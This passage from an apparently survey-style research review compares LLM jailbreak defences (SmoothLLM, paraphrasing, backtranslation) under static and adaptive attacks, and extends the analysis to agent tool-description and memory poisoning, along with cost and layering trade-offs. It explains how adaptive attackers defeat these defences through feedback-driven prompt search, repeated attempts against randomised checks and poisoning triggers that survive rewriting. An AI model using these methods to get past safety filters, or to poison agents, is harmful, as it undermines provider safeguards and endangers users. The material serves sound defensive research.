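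Zhang and colleagues got their lowest rate, 30%, by combining SemanticSmooth with decoding on one guard and one model. The two methods failed on mostly different requests, so one could catch some of what the other missed. The combined system also refused 84% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 26% for Qwen with no defence.

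## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defence

The disguises in the last section, like most of the attacks before them, were not adapted to the defence. Wang and colleagues also ran PAIR against the defended systems. Theirs is the only experiment that compares paraphrasing, SmoothLLM and backtranslation under an adaptive attack. The attacking model, Vicuna-13B, read each reply from the defended system and used it to write the next prompt. It could try up to 60 prompts per request, in 20 parallel conversations of three rounds each.

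These are the defence success rates (DSRs) over 50 requests. PAIR generated the "replayed" prompts against the undefended model and the "adaptive" prompts against the defended one.

| Target model | PAIR prompts | No defence | Paraphrasing | SmoothLLM | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | Replayed | 8% | 80% | 76% | 94% |
| Vicuna-13B | Adaptive | 8% | 4% | 2% | 56% |
| Llama-2-13B | Replayed | 64% | 90% | 98% | 98% |
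| Llama-2-13B | Adaptive | 64% | 54% | 82% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Replayed | 36% | 78% | 70% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Adaptive | 36% | 64% | 28% | 76% |

On Vicuna, paraphrasing and SmoothLLM went from stopping most attacks to stopping almost none. Backtranslation lost a lot too, but it still stopped about half of the attacks that would have worked on the bare model. (The paper's text puts the other defences at up to 12% in this test, but the highest figure in its table is 6%, for the response check.)

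The most useful comparison is between the adaptive rows and the column with no defence, because PAIR had the same number of tries in both. In that comparison, SmoothLLM helped only on Llama 2, paraphrasing helped only on GPT-3.5, and backtranslation helped on all three models.

### Why feedback worked when gradients didn't

Robey and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on SmoothLLM by optimising GCG suffixes on a stand-in for it. They concluded that adaptive attacks were no stronger than ordinary ones, and Robey repeats this in his thesis. But the suffixes could work on SmoothLLM only if the stand-in resembled it closely enough.

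PAIR doesn't need a stand-in for the defence, because the replies it receives already reflect the random character changes, the vote or the paraphraser. It can therefore discard prompts that fail and develop those that partly succeed, even if the attacking model isn't told that there is a defence.

PAIR also searches for a different kind of prompt. A 20-token suffix that still works after random character changes may be rare or nonexistent, whereas a persuasive story stays readable with a few wrong letters and keeps its plot when paraphrased. There are probably many such stories, so a fairly simple search can find one.

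Some of the drop between the replayed and adaptive rows may come from extra tries rather than from learning from replies. A replayed prompt gets one try against the defence, while adaptive PAIR gets up to 60. If each of 60 unrelated prompts had a 5% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. A fair control would replay all 60 prompts that PAIR wrote for the undefended model and count a success if any worked.

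Two things may explain why backtranslation held up better. First, the attacker needs an answer that is useful but hides its purpose, and these goals conflict. Second, backtranslation gives every refused prompt the same stock message, which Wang and colleagues chose to avoid leaking useful information, so the attacker can't tell which prompts came closest to working. Paraphrasing and SmoothLLM return the target model's own words, so an attacker can learn from a half-hearted refusal that a prompt is nearly working.

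A simple test of how much the refusal message matters would be to give paraphrasing and SmoothLLM the same stock refusal as backtranslation and run PAIR again. If their scores rose sharply, developers could get some of backtranslation's advantage by changing only the refusal message.

A defence can work from the model's answer and still fail. The response check also ignores the attacker's wording, but it depends on the model's judgement of harm, and its defence success rate (DSR) on Vicuna fell from 32% to 6%.

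### What 50 requests can show

With 50 requests, a DSR of 56% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 70%. The gap between backtranslation and the other two defences on Vicuna is much too large to be due to chance. But backtranslation's lead over paraphrasing on GPT-3.5 is only six requests, which could easily be due to chance.

The same caution applies to the four adaptive results that are worse than no defence. SmoothLLM did worse by three requests on Vicuna and four on GPT-3.5, and paraphrasing by two on Vicuna and five on Llama 2. SmoothLLM could make things worse, because its vote amplifies an attack that survives in most copies. But it is safer to conclude that the defences gave no protection in these cases than that they did harm.

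Vicuna is also an unusually easy target. Its developers fine-tuned it from Llama 2 without any particular effort to make it safe, so PAIR can find many prompts that work, and backtranslation can rely less on the model to refuse. When PAIR attacked backtranslation on Llama 2, only three of the 50 requests got a harmful answer. A company with a well-trained model might therefore see results closer to the Llama 2 rows.

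On the other hand, Vicuna-13B was also the attacker. It is a small model from 2023, and a stronger one would probably write more inventive prompts and make better use of the replies. The experiment therefore shows neither the worst case nor the best case for current systems, where both target and attacker would be much more capable.

### Other adaptive tests of SmoothLLM

Two other papers report PAIR attacks on SmoothLLM with feedback, and they found a far smaller effect. These are attack success rates on Vicuna models:

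| Study | Target model | PAIR, no defence | PAIR replayed against SmoothLLM | PAIR adapted to SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | 92% | 24% | 98% |
| Ji and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | 76% | 46% | 48% |
| *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 52% | 60% |

The 2026 paper in the last row found small increases on other models too. Adapting PAIR to SmoothLLM raised the attack's success rate from 6% to 8% on Llama 2, from 24% to 28% on Qwen2.5, and from 34% to 40% on GPT-3.5.

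The number of copies might explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues ran SmoothLLM with three copies, whereas the smoothing defence in the 2026 paper uses ten by default. Suppose a prompt has a 20% chance of succeeding on each damaged copy. It succeeds on a majority of the copies about 10% of the time when there are three, but only about 0.6% of the time when there are ten. If the attacker tries 60 such prompts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9% against three copies and 32% against ten.

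Using more copies makes SmoothLLM harder to break through repeated attempts, provided each copy usually stops the attack. More copies wouldn't help against a prompt that succeeds on most of them, and PAIR is designed to find such prompts. The studies also used different judges and may have given PAIR different budgets, so we can't settle on a single figure for SmoothLLM's performance under adaptive attack.

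*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* justifies using PAIR by claiming that GCG can be adapted only to a defence with a gradient. This claim is too strict, since Athalye and colleagues attacked image defences without usable gradients by approximating the gradients. More importantly, PAIR is a general-purpose attack. Running it against a defended system is better than replaying old prompts, but it is not the same as designing an attack around the defence's weaknesses.

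Chen and colleagues searched for attacks against the whole defended system with full knowledge of how it worked, and models with SmoothLLM still refused 62% to 68% of the time. SmoothLLM did worse against PAIR on Vicuna in 2024, although PAIR used much less knowledge of the system. Chen and colleagues' search changed tokens, and SmoothLLM's random character changes are well suited to disrupting that kind of attack. An attacker's knowledge and computing power may therefore matter less than whether they search for the right kind of prompt.

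### SmoothLLM on JailbreakBench

These results are hard to compare partly because each team picks its own requests, settings and judge. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this in *JailbreakBench* with a shared set of 100 harmful requests, a public collection of attack prompts, a standard judge and a leaderboard. They wanted the benchmark to encourage adaptive attacks, and they accept attacks of any kind.

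Their own results for SmoothLLM, however, come from replayed prompts. They describe this as possibly the simplest type of evaluation and point out that it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate. These are the rates with ten copies and 10% swaps:

| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
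| PAIR | None | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 55% | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| Hand-written template | None | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand-written template | SmoothLLM | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Template with random search | None | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |
| Template with random search | SmoothLLM | 68% | 0% | 4% | 56% |

The last attack combines a fixed, hand-written template with a suffix found by random search. On Llama 2, SmoothLLM reduced its success rate from 90% to zero, which suggests that the attack relied on the suffix there. On Vicuna and GPT-4 it still succeeded more than half the time, probably because it relied mainly on the template. These prompts weren't designed to evade SmoothLLM, so an attacker doesn't always need to adapt to the defence.

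The benchmark also helps show whether replayed PAIR prompts fail because of SmoothLLM or only because the model's answers vary. Chao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which largely removes this variation. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna still fell from 69% to 55% with SmoothLLM, so changing a few letters seems to weaken some fluent prompts.

An adaptive attack that tries thousands of prompts and keeps whatever scores best may also find harmless answers that the judge marks as harmful. Chao and colleagues therefore don't allow attacks or defences submitted to the benchmark to use its final judge, Llama-3-70B. That judge agreed with the majority verdict of three experts on about 91% of 300 examples. The refusal-phrase rule agreed on only 56%, partly because a third of the examples were harmless questions chosen to sound dangerous.

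### Trying the same attack again

A random defence gives an attacker a new chance each time. If a prompt has probability p of getting through on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A defence that stops 98% of single attempts therefore fails about 87% of the time over 100 attempts. Here are some other values:

| Chance of success on one try | 10 tries | 60 tries | 100 tries |
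|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 70% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 26% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 10% |

The attacker doesn't need to learn anything between tries, only to recognise a harmful answer when one arrives.

SmoothLLM is vulnerable to repeated attempts because it picks new characters to change each time. Paraphrasing is also vulnerable if the paraphraser varies its wording, as it did in the original tests by Jain and colleagues. Backtranslation has no deliberate random step, but both of its models may vary their output, and if they do, the guessed prompt or the refusal can change between attempts.

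A measured attack success rate of 2% could mean that every prompt has a 2% chance of working, or that one prompt in 50 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, resending a failed prompt is useless, so the attacker has to try different ones. Researchers could tell these cases apart by sending each prompt many times and reporting its success rate, but most results in this field give only an average.

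A developer could also make the random choices depend on the prompt, so that the same text always gets the same changes. That would stop an attacker from getting different changes by resending the prompt, but it wouldn't achieve much more, because changing a single word would produce a new set.

### Limiting the number of attempts

The obvious way to counter repeated attempts is to cap how many prompts a user can send or to ban accounts that keep sending harmful ones. Wang and colleagues didn't include such limits in their experiment, but some arithmetic shows roughly how much the limits could help.

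If each try has a 2% chance of success, a service can allow no more than five tries to keep the attacker's overall chance below 10%. No chat service could limit ordinary users to five prompts, so capping all prompts is a poor defence. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR averaged 30 to 88 queries per request on *JailbreakBench*, depending on the model. A person could send that many in an afternoon.

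A ban based on refusals is more promising because it counts only suspicious prompts. If the provider bans an account after ten refusals, the attacker has about an 18% chance of success with that account. With ten accounts, the chance is back to 87%. The effect of a ban therefore depends largely on how hard it is to open a new account, which the defence does not affect.

Ordinary users get refused too. Someone whose harmless prompts are refused 2% of the time would reach ten refusals after about 500 prompts, so the provider would have to count refusals over a short period or give more weight to stronger signs of an attack. Jain and colleagues similarly suggested that the perplexity filter could help identify malicious users as part of a larger moderation effort.

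SmoothLLM and backtranslation also produce information that could help against an attacker who adapts. If the altered copies of a prompt get a mixture of refusals and harmful answers, the prompt is suspicious even when most of the responses are refusals. A prompt is also suspicious if the target model answered it but refused the request that backtranslation inferred from the answer. Using these signs to review accounts might be more useful than refusing individual prompts, though this would need testing.

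Query limits are much less effective against an attacker using GCG, who can run all of its queries on an open model and send only the finished suffix to the commercial one. In the *JailbreakBench* tests, the attack combining a prompt template with random search needed an average of three queries on GPT-3.5, not counting the earlier work on the template and starting suffix. The same attack needed about 1,000 on GPT-4, where a limit would have had more effect.

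### Learning from refused prompts

Another response is to change the defence as the attempts come in. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) trained a small language model to rewrite each prompt before the target model reads it. They first taught it to turn jailbreaks back into the clean requests behind them, then rewarded it when the target model refused rewritten jailbreaks and gave good answers to rewritten harmless prompts.

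The rewriter keeps learning while in use. Whenever the target model refuses a prompt, the system treats that prompt as harmful and trains the rewriter so that the model also refuses similar prompts. An attacker who keeps making small changes to a refused prompt should therefore be less likely to succeed with each new version.

Many similar prompts in a row could push the rewriter too far in one direction. To prevent this, Kaneko and colleagues split each update g into a part g∥ that points the same way as recent updates and a part g⊥ that is new. They then use

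g′ = λg∥ + g⊥

with λ set to 0.01, so the repeated part counts for only a hundredth of its normal size.

They tested the new rewriter with prompts from several iterative attacks. Llama Guard scored GPT-4o mini's answers for harmfulness, with lower scores being safer. On AutoDAN prompts, the score was 0.67 with no defence, 0.63 with paraphrasing, 0.56 with SmoothLLM, 0.40 with the new rewriter without online learning, and 0.23 with online learning. The weak results for paraphrasing and SmoothLLM are also useful because GPT-4o mini is newer than most of the models in the original tests.

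The attacks had optimised their prompts on the undefended model. The method is meant for a contest in which both the attacker and the rewriter adapt, but in this test only the rewriter could. PAIR would be a natural test because it could respond to each update to the rewriter as it happened.

Learning from users also gives an attacker something new to exploit. The system treats every refused prompt as harmful, so an attacker could send a long series of harmless questions that the target model tends to refuse, and gradually teach the rewriter to cause refusals for everyone. Kaneko and colleagues mix in old training examples and penalise large changes to the rewriter, which should slow this down. But they introduced these measures to stop the rewriter from forgetting its training, and deliberate abuse is harder to prevent.

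### The study that broke twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues' October 2025 study is the broadest adaptive test of defences for language models. They attacked twelve defences, but none of the three covered here.

Their attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some prompts, scores them against the defended system, selects the most promising and uses them to improve the next round. PAIR is a small version of this. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker:

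| Attacker | How it improves its prompts |
|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Uses the model's gradients to choose better tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains a language model to write prompts that score well |
| Search | Has a language model vary the best prompts found so far |
| Human | More than 500 people compete to find prompts that work |

They consider the gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend the other three, which need only text. They chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work on each defence, so the results don't rank the defences:

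| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% on all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% on the first three, 71% on PIGuard |
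| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% on Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% on MELON |

Some of these defences had looked excellent against static attacks. MetaSecAlign went from 2% to 96%, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had shown rates as low as 1%. (The figure for Data Sentinel is accuracy at the task the attacker substituted, about the same as with no defence.)

The study tested only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. It tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else. The study therefore provides little direct evidence of how a jailbreak would get through a paraphraser, and it does not prove that SmoothLLM or backtranslation fails more than 90% of the time.

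The twelve defences work in very different ways, and all of them did far worse once the attacker adapted. This makes the good results of input transformations against replayed prompts much less convincing. The most successful attacks didn't use gradients, so the difficulty of attacking input transformations with gradients is no longer a reason for optimism.

Of the twelve defences, MELON is the most similar to backtranslation because it also runs the model twice and compares the results. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the model still takes the same actions, MELON treats them as caused by hidden instructions. A search given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time by finding instructions that took effect only in the first run. When given full details of the method, the search succeeded 95% of the time.

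An attacker might similarly adapt to backtranslation by searching for harmful answers that lead the second model to infer an innocent request. PAIR had some success against backtranslation with at most 60 prompts and without using any information about how the defence worked. A longer search designed around backtranslation would very probably do better, although someone would have to run it to find out how much better.

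On a selected group of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69% and the human participants in 100%. The human figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, so it measures what hundreds of people can do together rather than what one attacker can expect. It is still a fair measure for a public chatbot, because once one person finds a working prompt, others can copy it.

### How strong an attacker to assume

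Jain and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues would judge these results differently because they disagree about what a defence is for.

Jain and colleagues argue that the attacker's real limit is computation, so they set their cap at the 513,000 model evaluations that GCG used in their tests. For images, researchers usually limit how much the attacker can change each picture, so that a person wouldn't notice. That limit makes little sense for a chatbot, since nobody inspects the prompt before the model reads it.

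They also think it is reasonable to rely on secrecy. Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID, for example, get much of their security from keeping their parameters hidden. They say researchers already know that perfect white-box robustness is out of reach, so insisting on it would mean rejecting defences that could be useful in practice.

Nasr and colleagues start from the usual assumption in computer security, associated with the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that the attacker knows how the system works. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation an attack needs if that amount is beyond any current technology, as it is in cryptography. They also want human testers to receive the details of any defence they attack.

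The MELON result gives a rough idea of how much it helps to keep a defence's design secret. Hiding the design reduced the attack success rate from 95% to 76%, which is useful, but a company should not depend on it. Hiding other information might help more. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the detectors, they gave their search the detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas an outside attacker would often see only whether the prompt got through.

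Robey and colleagues argue that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker, because GCG takes about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, while SmoothLLM typically uses no more than 20 to stop it.

That comparison leaves out harmless prompts. The provider has to run the extra copies for every prompt, since it doesn't know in advance which ones are attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, using 20 copies means generating 190,000 extra answers for each attack, which is close to what GCG requires. The attacker may also be able to reuse a suffix on many requests.

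The argument fails for PAIR. On GPT-4, PAIR averaged 51 queries per request in the *JailbreakBench* tests. If SmoothLLM made ten copies of each query, the provider would have to generate 510 answers instead of 51. The attacker would still have to run a model to write the queries, but the provider would do most of the work.

For paraphrasing and SmoothLLM, the disagreement about attackers matters less than it seems. PAIR stayed well within the limits that Jain and colleagues set, with no access to any model's parameters and at most 60 prompts per request, yet both defences had almost no effect against it on Vicuna. Paraphrasing helped more on GPT-3.5, where it stopped 14 of the 32 attacks that worked on the undefended model. Someone who only wants to make attacks take more effort could reasonably consider that useful.

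The dispute matters more for backtranslation, which stopped between half and five sixths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. For a defence that needs no training, this is a good result by Jain and colleagues' standard. By Nasr and colleagues' standard, the test was only a first attempt at breaking the defence, because it used a weak attacking model and a small budget, and backtranslation shouldn't be called robust until much stronger attacks have failed.

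## What the defences cost, and their use in agents and layered systems

Providers run these defences on every prompt, and nearly all prompts come from ordinary users. A defence can give those users worse answers, block their harmless requests or make them wait longer, and the provider pays for the extra computation.

Wang and colleagues measured answer quality and running time with paraphrasing, SmoothLLM and backtranslation. GPT-4 rated the answers to MT-Bench's 80 harmless prompts out of 10. The timing tests ran Vicuna-13B on one GPU, with each answer capped at 300 tokens.

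| Defence | Quality, Llama-2-13B | Quality, Vicuna-13B | Quality, GPT-3.5-turbo | Seconds per harmless prompt | Seconds per GCG prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.36 | 6.80 | 8.71 | 41.6 | 53.8 |
| SmoothLLM, three copies | 5.81 | 5.89 | 7.35 | 128.1 | 88.2 |
| Paraphrasing | 7.23 | 6.69 | 8.43 | 45.4 | 31.7 |
| Backtranslation | 7.26 | 6.34 | 8.60 | 86.9 | 78.2 |
| Backtranslation, stopping early | – | – | – | 49.9 | 61.7 |

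SmoothLLM did worst on both counts. It answers a damaged version of the user's prompt, so any answer can get worse. Backtranslation does harm only when it refuses harmless prompts, so a small drop in its average score can mean that most users notice nothing and a few get no answer.

Jain and colleagues found that paraphrasing reduced performance more than it did here. On AlpacaEval, performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. The measure may explain part of the difference, because AlpacaEval counts wins against another model, and a slightly worse answer can turn a narrow win into a defeat. The paraphraser, GPT-3.5-turbo, also occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and replied by thanking the user for the information. A newer paraphraser would probably make this mistake less often.

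Retokenisation, tried as a milder option, still reduced performance noticeably. At the dropout rate that worked best against attacks, Vicuna's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. Retokenisation also splits the prompt into more tokens, which leaves less room for other text in the context window.

### How much SmoothLLM hurts ordinary answers

Robey and colleagues call SmoothLLM's loss of quality modest but not negligible. Their main example is PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when SmoothLLM made 20 copies of each prompt and changed 5% of the characters in each copy.

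That figure is for patches, which gave the weakest protection against GCG. With swaps at the same settings, the score was 64.3%. PIQA questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50%. Swaps therefore removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. A fair assessment of SmoothLLM would compare safety and quality under the same type of perturbation.

The SmoothLLM paper also says that scores with and without the defence are particularly close on OpenBookQA and ToxiGen. On OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, this is a fair description when 2% of the characters are changed. At 5%, with 20 copies, Llama 2 fell from 33.8% to 24.8% with swaps and 25.6% with patches, which is about the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. ToxiGen asks whether a statement is hateful, and the undefended models scored only 52% to 53%, so close to chance that the defence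 could hardly lower their scores.

More copies helped on PIQA. With swaps, Llama 2 scored 55.1% with two copies and 64.3% with 20. Robey and colleagues attribute this to a better estimate of the majority vote, but the vote is on whether the answers are harmful, so it shouldn't favour correct ones. Ties might explain some of the improvement. If the judge looks for refusal phrases and one of two copies returns a confused apology, the tie counts as a refusal and the user gets the apology.

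### Code, quotations and long documents

Random character changes do the most harm where exact text matters. If a program swaps a share q of the characters, a string of n characters survives intact with a probability of roughly

(1 − q)ⁿ

At 5% damage, an 11-digit phone number survives in about 57% of copies. A computer program of 2,000 characters gets about 100 changes.

A model can often repair a misspelt English word from the rest of the sentence, but a wrong digit usually leaves a plausible number, so the model can't detect the change. The same is true of passwords, doses and variable names. SmoothLLM is also a poor fit for requests to proofread a text or quote it exactly, because the model can't separate the user's mistakes from the ones SmoothLLM added.

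Paraphrasing changes a prompt less randomly but can still damage it. A paraphraser might tidy up the sentence the user wanted help with, or describe a piece of code instead of copying it. Jain and colleagues capped their paraphrases at 100 tokens, which is enough for most short questions but would cut off a long document. They also suspected that quality would fall further when a prompt includes worked examples.

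Backtranslation doesn't change the user's text, so it should suit all of these tasks better. It can still reject a harmless answer if it misinterprets the answer or if the answer contains a phrase on its list.

Long prompts also change which defence requires the least computation. Suppose a user submits a 2,000-token document and gets a 300-token answer. A paraphraser would have to generate about 2,000 extra tokens, and models generate tokens much more slowly than they process input. SmoothLLM with ten copies processes 20,000 tokens and generates 3,000 in total. Backtranslation with early stopping processes roughly 500 extra tokens, including those for its filter, and generates about 40. It works from the answer, so it doesn't have to process the document again.

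### Waiting and computing

Without early stopping, backtranslation writes a full second answer that nobody sees. Limiting that answer to 20 tokens reduced the extra time per harmless prompt from 45 seconds to 8.

The averages don't show how long a user waits before an answer starts to appear. Chatbots usually show an answer as they write it. With paraphrasing, they can start once the paraphrase is ready, which took about four extra seconds in the test. Backtranslation guesses the request from the complete answer, so the chatbot can't safely show any of the answer until the check finishes. On the hardware that Wang and colleagues used, the user would have waited about 50 seconds to see anything. Newer hardware would shorten the wait, but the answer would still arrive all at once.

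SmoothLLM took three times as long as the bare model in this test, as one would expect if the three copies ran one after another. Robey and colleagues got very different timings. On Vicuna with swaps, two copies took 3.7 seconds and ten took 4.2. They probably ran the copies side by side, since a graphics processor can often handle several prompts together with little delay. (The answers were probably shorter too, given how fast they were.)

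SmoothLLM doesn't have to keep users waiting. But it uses capacity that a busy provider would otherwise give to other customers, and the provider still has to pay for ten answers.

SmoothLLM, paraphrasing and backtranslation without early stopping were all faster on GCG prompts than on harmless ones, and paraphrasing was also faster on GCG prompts than the undefended model. This is presumably because a refusal is much shorter than a harmful answer. The speedup won't help a provider much, since attacks make up a tiny share of its traffic.

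### Transforming only suspicious prompts

A provider could reduce these costs by following Jain and colleagues' suggestion and transforming only the prompts that a detector flags.

The average time per prompt is

T = T₀ + D + F × X

where T₀ is the time without a defence, D is the detector's own time, F is the share of prompts it flags and X is the extra time for the defence. If a share π of prompts are attacks, f is the detector's false-positive rate and t is the share of attacks it catches, then

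F = (1 − π)f + πt

When attacks are rare, F is almost the same as the false-positive rate f, so f determines almost all of the extra computation. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and f is 9%, the detector flags about 900 harmless prompts for every attack.

For the perplexity filter that checks ten-token windows, f averaged 9% over five models and was 15% on Vicuna. Here are the average seconds per prompt that follow from the times above, leaving out the detector's own time:

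| Defence | f = 1% | f = 9% | f = 15% | Every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 41.6 | 41.9 | 42.1 | 45.4 |
| Backtranslation, stopping early | 41.6 | 42.3 | 42.8 | 49.9 |
| Backtranslation | 42.0 | 45.6 | 48.4 | 86.9 |
| SmoothLLM, three copies | 42.4 | 49.4 | 54.5 | 128.1 |
| SmoothLLM, ten copies in turn | 45.3 | 75.2 | 97.7 | 415.6 |

Running SmoothLLM only on prompts flagged by a detector greatly reduces the compute it uses. A detector saves little time with paraphrasing or early-stopping backtranslation, which use little enough compute to run on every prompt. For paraphrasing, the main benefit would be better answers, because the model would respond to most users' original wording.

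The quality loss also shrinks roughly in proportion to f, the fraction of prompts flagged. If the detector flagged 9% of prompts at random, SmoothLLM's loss of 1.55 points on Llama 2 would fall to about 0.14. But flagging isn't random, because a perplexity filter is likely to pick out code, tables and unusual names, which character changes damage most. The average loss would look small even though the same programmers repeatedly got bad answers.

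The bigger problem is that attacks the detector misses never reach the defence. If the detector flags a share t of attacks and the defence stops a share s of those, the whole system stops only t × s. The perplexity filter barely affected PAIR on Vicuna, so hardly any PAIR prompts would reach a defence placed behind it. The combination would work against gibberish prompts, but the filter could block those without the second defence.

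Detecting fluent attacks would require judging what a prompt means, and any detector will make mistakes. A fast defence could be most useful here. A provider could set the detector to flag 30% of prompts, which would be intolerable if the provider refused them all. Running early-stopping backtranslation on the flagged prompts instead would add only about 6% to the average time. Backtranslation could still cause false refusals, but only on those prompts.

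### When the hostile text isn't the user's

An AI agent reads emails, web pages, tool descriptions and its own stored notes, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of them. A planted instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding an email, and the model then has no reason to refuse it even if a defence restates it plainly.

Backtranslation would struggle here in particular because it doesn't check whether the user asked for an action. If an agent forwards an email because of a planted instruction, the guessing model will infer a harmless request to forward an email.

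SmoothLLM is also awkward to use in agents. At every step, the system would need to collect and compare the actions proposed for all the copies of the prompt before carrying out any of them. A task with 20 steps and ten copies per step would take 200 calls to the model.

Zhan and colleagues, who tested the two-stage attack on paraphrasing, also attacked seven other defences on two types of agent. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time in every case. They also succeeded more often than the original attacks had on agents with no defence.

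### Damaging tool descriptions

Agents with thousands of available tools use a retriever, a program that picks the tools whose descriptions best match the user's request. In *From Allies to Adversaries*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted malicious tools on a simulated platform that could steal users' requests, block other tools or push the agent towards a tool the attacker chose. In one version of the attack, an optimised suffix in the malicious tool's description made it match the targeted requests.

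They then applied SmoothLLM with 5% swaps:

| Outcome | GPT-4o mini, no defence | GPT-4o mini, SmoothLLM | Llama 3, no defence | Llama 3, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever selects the malicious tool | 99.2% | 41.7% | 99.2% | 31.1% |
| Model calls the malicious tool | 99.2% | 39.9% | 82.0% | 18.8% |

Most of the benefit came at the retrieval stage, before the language model made any decision. The swaps made the tool's description match the request less well, so the retriever often left the tool out. When the retriever did select it, GPT-4o mini still called it 96% of the time. The researchers conclude that SmoothLLM does little to stop a model from calling a malicious tool. That is right for GPT-4o mini, but on Llama 3 the share of retrieved tools that the model called fell from 83% to 60%.

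This is a good result for a defence designed for a different job, but the attacker didn't adapt to SmoothLLM. The study also describes a second version of the attack, for retrievers whose parameters are secret, which fills the tool's description with ordinary user requests instead of gibberish. These descriptions had an average perplexity of 16, close to the 13 of normal tools and far below the 267 of the optimised version. They should still match the user's request after SmoothLLM adds a few spelling mistakes. The study reports only one set of SmoothLLM results and doesn't compare the defence's effect on the two versions.

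SmoothLLM also made the retriever worse at finding legitimate tools, though the study gives no figure. Tool descriptions contain a lot of text that must stay exact. One tool in the experiment has a 28-character name, which would survive 5% character swaps intact only about a quarter of the time. If the agent saw only the damaged name, it could easily call a tool that doesn't exist. The researchers also warn about cost, because tool prompts are long and SmoothLLM needs several answers to each one.

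### Paraphrasing what an agent remembers

Some agents keep notes between conversations. A language model selects and rewrites the facts worth keeping, and the agent later retrieves the notes that best match a new question. An attacker who gets a false note into this memory can influence answers for weeks, whereas an ordinary jailbreak affects one conversation.

Some agent memory systems rewrite text before storing it to save space, which also works as an accidental paraphrase defence. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for AgentPoison, an earlier attack that does not account for this rewriting. AgentPoison succeeded 72% of the time on a personal assistant that stored text unchanged, but only 31%, 2% and 2% of the time on three memory systems that rewrite their notes.

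They then designed an attack to survive rewriting. It ties the false information to a trigger phrase that looks like a name, because language models tend to copy names exactly when they rewrite a sentence. This attack succeeded 99% of the time when text was stored unchanged and 83% to 95% of the time on the three systems that rewrite it.

Deliberate paraphrasing did little more. The researchers paraphrased every note before storing it and every question before looking for matching notes, and tried four different models as the paraphraser:

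| Attack | Success rate with paraphrasing |
|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 0% |
| The new trigger simply attached to the false information | 0% to 4% |
| MINJA, an earlier attack written in ordinary language | 27% to 30% |
| MemPoison | 77% to 89% |

One would expect this order from the jailbreak results. Paraphrasing stops an attack that depends on loosely attached text, does less against fluent text and does least against an attack built to survive paraphrasing. The attacker didn't need to know which paraphraser the agent used, because all four kept names unchanged, as a paraphraser must for the agent's memory to be useful.

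Paraphrasing also seems to have made the agent less accurate. In the paper's main experiments, agents under no attack answered 86% to 94% of ordinary questions correctly. With paraphrasing, agents under the MemPoison attack answered 76% to 82% correctly. The attack itself had barely affected accuracy elsewhere, so paraphrasing is the likely cause, but the study didn't test paraphrasing without an attack.

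A test on Hermes, an open-source agent, suggests that the point when notes are stored is a more promising place to defend memory. In Hermes, the language model decided what to store, and MemPoison succeeded 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. In an earlier test, where separate software chose what to store and Claude only wrote the answers, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. The two tests differed in other ways, but Claude seems to have been much better at keeping a bad note out than at ignoring it later.

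The researchers recommend stricter checks on what enters the agent's memory, a record of where each note came from, and another check when the agent retrieves the note, none of which depends on rewording the text.

### Combining layers

Providers can combine defences. Suppose one layer misses 20% of attacks and a second misses 30%. If their misses are independent, only 6% of attacks get past both. If every attack that gets past the first layer also gets past the second, 20% get past both, so the second layer adds no protection.

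Combining layers that check different things therefore helps. Pairing a classifier that reads the prompt with backtranslation, which works from the answer, will probably lead to fewer shared mistakes than pairing two defences that both reword the prompt. But an attacker who adapts will look for prompts that beat both layers, so multiplying their miss rates is likely to underestimate the combined miss rate.

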